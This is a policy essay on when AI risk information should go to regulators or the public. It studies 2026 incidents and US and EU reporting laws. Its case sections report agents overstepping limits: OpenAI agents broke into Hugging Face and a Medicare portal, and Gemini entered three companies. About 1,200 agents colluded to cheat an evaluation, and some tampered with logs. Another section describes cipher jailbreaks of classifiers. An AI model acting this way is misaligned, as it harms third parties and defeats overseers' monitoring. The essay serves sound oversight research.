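# When AI Risk Information Should Go Privately to Regulators and When to the Public

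## What AI risk information is there, and who could be told?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They test each model before release, monitor it afterwards and use their newest models in their own research. So they are usually the first to learn that a model can do something dangerous, that a safeguard has failed or that a model has caused damage. Some governments now require them to share some of this information. California did so in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the Californian law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and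 public bodies check their claims.

A developer can publish a finding on its website, send it to a single official in confidence, or choose one of many arrangements in between. Two older fields have dealt with this choice for decades, from opposite starting points. Securities law requires listed companies to publish material information (roughly, what a reasonable investor would probably consider important), and a company that wants to withhold something has to justify it. In computer security, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Some AI risk information resembles a company's bad news and some resembles a software flaw, so the comparison is of little use until we know which kind we are dealing with.

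### The kinds of information

Capability information is what a developer knows about what a model can do. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a significant leap in its Mythos model's cyber capabilities before releasing the model. Capability information also includes the operational detail behind such a finding, such as working attack code that a model wrote for an unpatched software flaw. People use "disclosing a dangerous capability" for both, which causes much confusion, because the general finding is mainly useful as a warning while the code is useful to an attacker.

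Weaknesses in the safeguards around a model are a separate kind of risk information. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to unpublished versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers. The testers got requests past the classifiers by writing them in cipher, and found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many subjects. The companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers.

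Incident information concerns an event in which a model or its safeguards failed, such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but stopped short of one, as when an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and a firewall happens to block it. Official definitions draw the line between the two in different places. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the European Union's AI Act ties a "serious incident" to harm that has happened. California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. The same event can therefore count as an incident in California but not under the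 European definition. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect information on near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI.

Developers also have information about how they use unreleased models internally. Anthropic has said that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers also report how long such models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They worry that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could tamper with safety research or poison its successor's training data without any customer being in a position to notice.

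Safety plans describe which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan, in which the company "aims" to inform the authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

### The possible recipients

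The affected party can usually act soonest. If an AI agent has entered a company's servers, the company can change its passwords and look for damage. To do that, it needs to know when and how the agent got in, but not how the developer trained the model.

A regulator can compare reports from several companies and, unlike a member of the public, compel answers. In September 2026 California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in a continuing investigation that includes the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Security agencies can propose further tests of a model and prepare defences against what it can do. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest sending cyber matters to cybersecurity agencies and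 biological ones to biosecurity agencies, instead of sending everything to one office. They say a government recipient should be independent, able to keep the information secure, competent to understand it and empowered to respond, but they do not claim that governments already meet all these conditions.

Other developers and network defenders can check whether they have the same problem. A jailbreak written for one language model often works on others, which is why *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for channels that reach beyond the original developer. Kolt and colleagues would share risk information only with developers that contribute their own, so that none can benefit without contributing.

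Auditors can test a claim against evidence that stays unpublished. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal documents when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. One METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities in it.

The public cannot repair a classifier, but it includes the journalists, academics and civil society groups who, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, are often the first to spot a technology's harms. It also includes customers and voters, who can do something about a company or a government they no longer trust. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policy should often put public disclosure first. Kolt and colleagues leave the general public out of their table of recipients. In that table, details of training go only to government, while test results,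 incidents, near misses and safeguards go to government, participating developers and independent experts. The two proposals probably disagree less than this suggests, because they address different kinds of information. Bommasani and colleagues are mostly concerned with general practices, and they too want those who can fix a specific vulnerability to hear of it before everyone else. The appendices to Kolt and colleagues' proposal cover information as specific as evidence that a model can explain how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen.

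### Reasons for withholding and for publishing

The most serious reason for secrecy is the information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separates specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from ideas, because knowing that something is possible can be enough to guide a capable person. He adds that even public facts become more dangerous when somebody points out which of them matter. A developer can remove the data from a report and publish the rest, but announcing that a model has a new dangerous ability still reveals that the ability is achievable. Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller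 after the British government tried to ban it.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy, at least from the public's point of view, because the loss falls mainly on the company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports one developer's concern that figures for its training computation, combined with other details, could give competitors an idea of its proprietary approach. That may well be true, but it is only an argument against telling competitors. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company loses little by publishing what its rivals already know, and that it can give the rest to a government with good information security.

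An investigation also justifies some delay, but only until it is finished. To establish a cause, investigators have to reconstruct what the agent did, which permissions it had and who approved them, and their first account may be wrong.

Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment is seldom an official reason for withholding risk information, but it probably explains a fair amount of silence. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer that disclosed a risk before it had a remedy; without protection, actors may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Kolt and colleagues add that requiring developers to disclose test results may discourage rigorous testing. These problems are a stronger argument for legally protecting those who report, as Kolt and colleagues propose, than for withholding information from the public.

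The most obvious reason to publish is to warn people at risk who can't be reached individually. If a developer's agent attacks one company, the developer can call that company, but it has no way to contact everyone who runs a piece of vulnerable software.

Publication also lets outsiders find what insiders missed and hold a company to its commitments. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the silent companies manage their risks well and which do not manage them at all. A company that does speak up gains little credit and may invite criticism.

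Regulators need oversight too. If a warning goes only to an agency, nobody outside can tell whether the agency acted on it. The field also has few experts, and they move between its organizations. Among the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at the California office that receives incident reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. These moves don't imply anything improper, but they are a reason to make some of the record public.

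### Why a confidential report may become public anyway

Freedom-of-information laws let people request records that government bodies hold, so a report that a developer gives an agency in confidence may later become public. Exemption 4 of the US federal law lets agencies withhold "trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from a person" if the information is privileged or confidential. This protection depends largely on what "confidential" means, and the US Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* traces how that meaning changed. From 1974 the leading test was whether release would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

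The Supreme Court threw out that test in 2019. A newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked for five years of figures on food-stamp payments to individual shops. A trial court found that the predicted competitive harm was speculative and ordered the release. The Supreme Court held that nobody had to show such harm. Information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. The Justice Department advises agencies to consider both conditions, and says that an assurance can be implicit, for instance when an agency has long protected similar records.

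Under the first condition, an AI industry that has never published its near misses is well placed to keep them unpublished, even if the public would gain a lot from reading them. This applies only if the near misses count as "commercial" information, and some accounts of a model misbehaving may not. But if an agency says in advance that it will publish what it receives, the information stops being confidential when a company submits it. Confidentiality therefore depends heavily on what the agency announces before the first report arrives.

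The federal act applies only to federal agencies. California has its own public records law, but SB 53 fully exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from employees, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

### Four decisions instead of one

Asking whether information should be private or public is too simple, because disclosure involves four decisions. Bommasani and colleagues separate the first two, which are what a developer should disclose and to whom. The other two are how long any confidentiality lasts and which event, called a release trigger, ends it. The trigger could be a repair, a leak or a fixed date. Charnock and colleagues come close to covering all four decisions. They propose that a developer first tell auditors and regulators how its internal models relate to its public ones, then publish the same information after "a short delay",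 though they don't specify its length.

The best-known promise about sharing this information dates from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments. Others have joined since. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Information they cannot make public should still be shared with trusted actors, including the government of the country where they are headquartered.

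Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads this as a demand for proportionality, and goes through what a company knows before it starts to train a model. His clearest example is security. A company could state publicly that its protection against theft and sabotage is good enough to meet its commitments. It could then tell its government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached and what steps it has taken, so that the government can check the public claim.

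Other cases are less clear. Publishing the expected dates of a training run would help schools and job centres prepare but would also tip off competitors, and Belfield says these effects must be weighed against each other but not which matters more. He also seems to treat the two exceptions differently. Commercial sensitivity is weighed against the benefits of publication, whereas information about a computing cluster should go only to trusted actors "insofar as" full publication could increase risk. Read strictly, that would let a very small risk override a large public benefit, which is hard to reconcile with proportionality.

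Dividing information among recipients also makes it harder to check. Belfield points out that the length of a training run, the computation it uses, the size of its dataset and the capability the company expects should roughly fit together, so someone who has all four can notice when one looks wrong. Someone who gets only the expected capability has to take it on trust.

Neither the Seoul text nor Belfield's paper limits how long a company can withhold information or names an event that would end the secrecy. A company that withheld a data centre's security details from the public in 2024 could continue to withhold them after shutting the data centre down without breaking its promise.

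## How long did developers wait to report the AI incidents of 2026?

During training or testing in 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems or submitted forms to real websites without being asked to. Five dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer detected it, and when the affected party, a government and the public each learned of it. People who complain that a company took months to report an incident usually count from the day it happened, although the company may not have known about it for much of that time.

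### The five cases

The break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well two OpenAI models could attack computers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks, and broke into its servers between July 11 and July 13. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

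Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, after its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company again. It learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21. It also reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), which gives no date for that report.

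A month before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and got to the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email. The government told the public on September 24, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

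Google's case involved an outside testing firm, Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a May exercise in which Google's Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had an unintended internet connection. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies and stopped once it recognised they were real. Irregular says that in late July it notified the AI companies involved. Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, and according to Fischer and Presta it did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

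Anthropic's two cases were much milder. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It sent 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and the other nineteen to August.

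Another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it was labeled as spam, and no investigator had received it.

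| Case | Event | Detection by the developer | Notice to the affected party | Notice to a government | Notice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | Alert on July 19; link to Hugging Face found on July 20 | July 20 | EU AI Office, date unknown | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 | Services Australia, September 10; Prime Minister's office, September 19 | September 24, by the Australian government |
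| Three companies (Google) | May, exact dates unknown | Late July at the latest, when Irregular told Google | Google says it contacted them; date unknown | Unknown | September 18 |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, nineteen in August | Unknown | By October 9, exact date unknown | State Department and White House, by October 9 | October 9 |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July 18 | Late September | October 7 | Police, October 7; White House, by October 9 | October 9 |

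In three of the cases the affected party was a public body, so telling it also meant telling a government, but this did not guarantee that the news reached the right people. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds that Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

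### Slow detection and slow reporting

Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Reporting deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident, so even a rule requiring notice on the day of discovery could have left Services Australia unaware of the breach for up to 54 days.

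In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came from Anthropic not knowing what its model had done. Police criticised the company for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But Hoefer dates Anthropic's detection of the tip to late September, about ten weeks after the model sent it, and Anthropic called the police one to two weeks after that. One to two weeks is still rather slow for an event that takes a few sentences to explain.

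Slow detection can also let an incident happen again. If the visa application in May went unnoticed until after August, as seems likely, Anthropic missed its chance to prevent the other nineteen.

Google's delay in telling the public came after it knew what had happened. It knew by late July at the latest, and the public found out about seven weeks later. The date Google contacted the three companies is unknown, so the delay in telling them can't be divided into time before and after Google knew.

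OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day. Measured from that alert, OpenAI seems to have done best, but its technical report also lists several earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, limited what agents could do with it, and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but the agents were on the public internet again on July 8.

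OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the agents' messages to each other meant. This makes the date of "detection" hard to fix. A tool may flag a problem weeks before an on-call engineer notices it, and more weeks may pass before an executive hears of it. A deadline that starts when the executive finds out gives more time to companies where problems are slow to reach executives.

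On July 6, one day after finding the compromise, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about the flaw in its product that OpenAI's agents had exploited. There is a well-established route for reporting software flaws to the people who can fix them, but there was none for reporting the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's report mentions no notice about that behaviour to anyone outside the company before July 20. Up to July 7, these events were arguably a near miss for the outside world, and other developers running similar tests would have found the information useful.

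Developers can shorten the time before detection only by searching harder. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to go back through what Information Age describes as "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered outsiders' systems. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this search missed some transcripts, which it found in August while collecting material for METR, the independent evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

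That fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and might have stayed unnoticed for longer if Anthropic had not been preparing its records for an outsider. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company no reason to search its records for old incidents. If anything, it slightly discourages searching, because each incident the company finds brings a new deadline.

### The companies' reasons for waiting

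OpenAI has given the fullest explanation for its delay. According to Bot Mutiny, the company planned to finish investigating before telling the Australian agencies anything, so that it could give them the full story, but it now accepts that it should have shared its early findings.

Early accounts are often wrong, so the original reason for waiting has some merit, but in this case waiting did not produce a correct account. In its September 10 email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that by the end of the month OpenAI was saying that the model had retrieved internal files and credentials, and that its agents' activity had also affected three other agencies' websites. If the first notice was going to need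 correcting anyway, OpenAI could have sent it in August.

The wait also prolonged a security risk that had nothing to do with AI. Services Australia's security team confirmed the flaw in the portal on September 15, almost three months after the agent had used it. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government website that the people running the site were unaware of. There is no sign that anyone else found it in that time, but OpenAI could not have ruled that out in advance.

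OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and that it should have handled its response better. It promised support for the affected agencies, money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force to learn from the incidents. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, where OpenAI conceded that it had botched its handling of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

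The Australian government also waited to tell the public. Its cybersecurity staff read OpenAI's email on September 11, and the public heard thirteen days later. Staff spent some of that time confirming the website flaw and working on a repair, which is a good reason to delay disclosure. But in the tabled messages, staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

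Google gave no reason for its silence. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told Sabin that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with the testing firm, Irregular, on changes to its processes. Irregular said it had resolved all known problems on its side "weeks ago". So in the weeks before September 18, Google no longer needed to wait for the tests to be fixed. Protecting the three companies was also a weak reason to wait, since Google could have left out their names. Anthropic had publicly reported its own three incidents seven weeks earlier.

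*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's October 9 report covering the form submissions, says the company left out names and some details to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in the organisations' systems, and because the organisations had asked not to be named. It gives the same explanation for every case, though the explanation fits some cases better than others. If a model had exploited a flaw in someone's server, naming the owner could lead an attacker to it. But a police tip form is open to everyone by design, and Philadelphia's police department identified itself on the day the report came out without exposing anything. Anthropic also considered these events far less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents, with minimal real-world effect. That seems right, but it does not explain why the company took a week or more to call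 the police.

### What publication added

Hugging Face's post of July 16 immediately advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, which a private message to a regulator would not have done. The post also prompted OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face. It probably did less to identify the culprit, because the companies found the match by comparing credentials privately on July 20, and OpenAI would have had to contact Hugging Face for that anyway.

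For the rest of July, most of the detail came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reflects the difference between the two companies' accounts at the end of the month. But Hugging Face could see only its own servers, so it could not have known what the agents were trying to achieve, or that OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. In August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the lead-up had begun in May (*OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the full technical report on August 26.

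On the same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the main findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had used the unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days working to get the scoring system to accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. For other developers, this is perhaps the most useful fact in the affair, because it suggests that an ordinary test with an automatic score can be enough to set off an attack on a third party.

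OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from July 7 to July 13. This leaves out the alerts of June 27 and July 5, for which the public depends on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report, though the investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the copy posted on the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates an air crash, by law if necessary.

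METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind. Searching the training data would help to explain why the models had learned to behave like this, which six days on site had not been enough to establish. METR also suggests that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts to the public sooner. That would have helped in Australia, where OpenAI held back the basic facts until it could supply the rest.

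According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Australia began a rapid review of what AI companies should have to report.

The press and parliament supplied much of the rest. Without *The Wall Street Journal*, the public might still not know about Gemini and the three companies. The public learned in late November that OpenAI's email had taken nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, because Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, had asked for the documents.

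## What must AI developers report today, and how much of it is published?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws requiring frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public body. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, and both laws take effect on January 1, 2027. In the EU, developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The United States has no federal equivalent, and Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty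 to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Published or summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Reports exempt from public-records law, with no end date | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
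| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; suitable authority as in California | Same, including after transfer to another agency | Same documents; annual summary from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; suitable authority as in California | Same | Same documents, plus redacted audits from 2028; annual summary by 2029 |
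| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Article 78 of the Act | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | No statutory deadline; the White House demands immediate disclosure | NIST, NSA and CISA | Ordinary federal records law, including Exemption 4 | Nothing required |

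### The definition the three states share

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the definition of a critical safety incident that New York and Illinois later adopted. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
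- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

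These thresholds are very high. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, none of the three laws would require its developer to report the theft until someone was hurt.

The report can be very short. The state forms ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. That is a weakness because first accounts are often wrong, as OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was.

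California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test. This test makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion, but it leaves open whose belief counts. At OpenAI, for example, on-call staff had some of the important facts about the Hugging Face agents weeks before the company's leaders understood them.

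None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the affected party. A company whose model broke into someone else's computers could comply by reporting it to a state office without telling the victim. Merken and Scarcella point out that all fifty states have data-breach laws, which require companies to notify people whose personal information has been exposed. But the victim can't notify its customers of a breach it doesn't know about, and those laws don't cover stolen source code or a flaw in a web portal that exposes no personal data.

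### What the states publish and what they keep

Most of what the public gets is general material that the companies write themselves. A large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework describing how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

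Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law's rules on frameworks and model reports, and must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Developers may redact all these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, so readers usually learn that something is missing. But the company makes the first decision about what is necessary, and it doesn't have to publish the missing text when the five years are over. Under the Seoul commitments, companies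 promised to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society. The state laws don't require this for trade secrets, so a trade secret of little value can stay hidden even if publishing it would help a great many people.

In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the audit report in redacted form, and the company may still redact it if they ask for access. Another clause exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of" the state from records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but the law does not make clear how.

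The states treat incident reports differently from these documents. All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. The California Legislature justified this by the risk that publication could endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold working attack code and to delay an account during the response, but a poor reason to withhold the date and a plain description of an incident years after the developer has fixed the problem. None of the laws sets a date or event that would end the exemption. A developer can publish its own report at any time, so in practice it has the most say over when the public finds out.

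The same exemption covers reports on internal use. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in California, but New York and Illinois have to agree to the change. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. With a quarterly schedule, the state could receive its first summary about such a model after the public already knows the model exists. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers instead write a new report each time they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Indicators of insider threats would go mainly to regulators in confidence,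 which implies that much of the rest could go into a public summary.

The states also differ on what one agency may pass to another. In California and Illinois, officials may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Neither law gives the same permission for internal-use summaries, and both direct officials to give access only to staff with a specific need to know. In New York, officials may share both kinds of document with other government bodies, and the documents remain exempt from records requests afterward. Arnold and Llerena (2026) find the limit on sharing summaries confusing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They are right, because the summaries are the most likely of these documents to reveal something that matters to national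 security, and a state emergency office can do little about it alone.

The California and Illinois laws protect staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger directly to the attorney general or a federal authority, or to a responsible colleague. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients, but neither law includes journalists.

That leaves the annual summaries. Each state's officials must send the governor and legislators "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents they have reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because only a handful of companies train frontier models and the press has already covered the worst events. At first, though, a shortage of incidents seems the more likely problem. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far has clearly met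 the definition, so California's first summary, due from January 2027, may have little or nothing to aggregate.

### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

Californian officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Arnold and Llerena had tested the breach against the definition in July and reached a similar but more hesitant conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. An incident must satisfy all three elements of that clause.

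One required element is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this could be argued either way. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but one could also say that they were using every available means to finish the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigators strengthened the evidence in August, when they found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, this element is probably met.

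The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and this element seems to be met. The breach happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI designed that evaluation to measure how well the models could attack targets inside a closed environment, not whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The breach cost little money and hurt nobody, which is far short of the mass casualties in the definition. However, the agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, both on a small scale, and these are two of the three routes to catastrophe that the law lists. The law also doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer that already believed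 its models could do this might argue that the incident demonstrated nothing new, and on that reading companies that expect more danger would have less to report.

The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but other officials could have reached the opposite one. In future cases the developer must make this judgement first, within days, and while having a financial interest in the answer. Outside investigators needed six days on OpenAI's premises to establish what the agents had been doing. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection more generally, arguing that reports are meant to produce this information, so it makes little sense to require a report only once the information is known.

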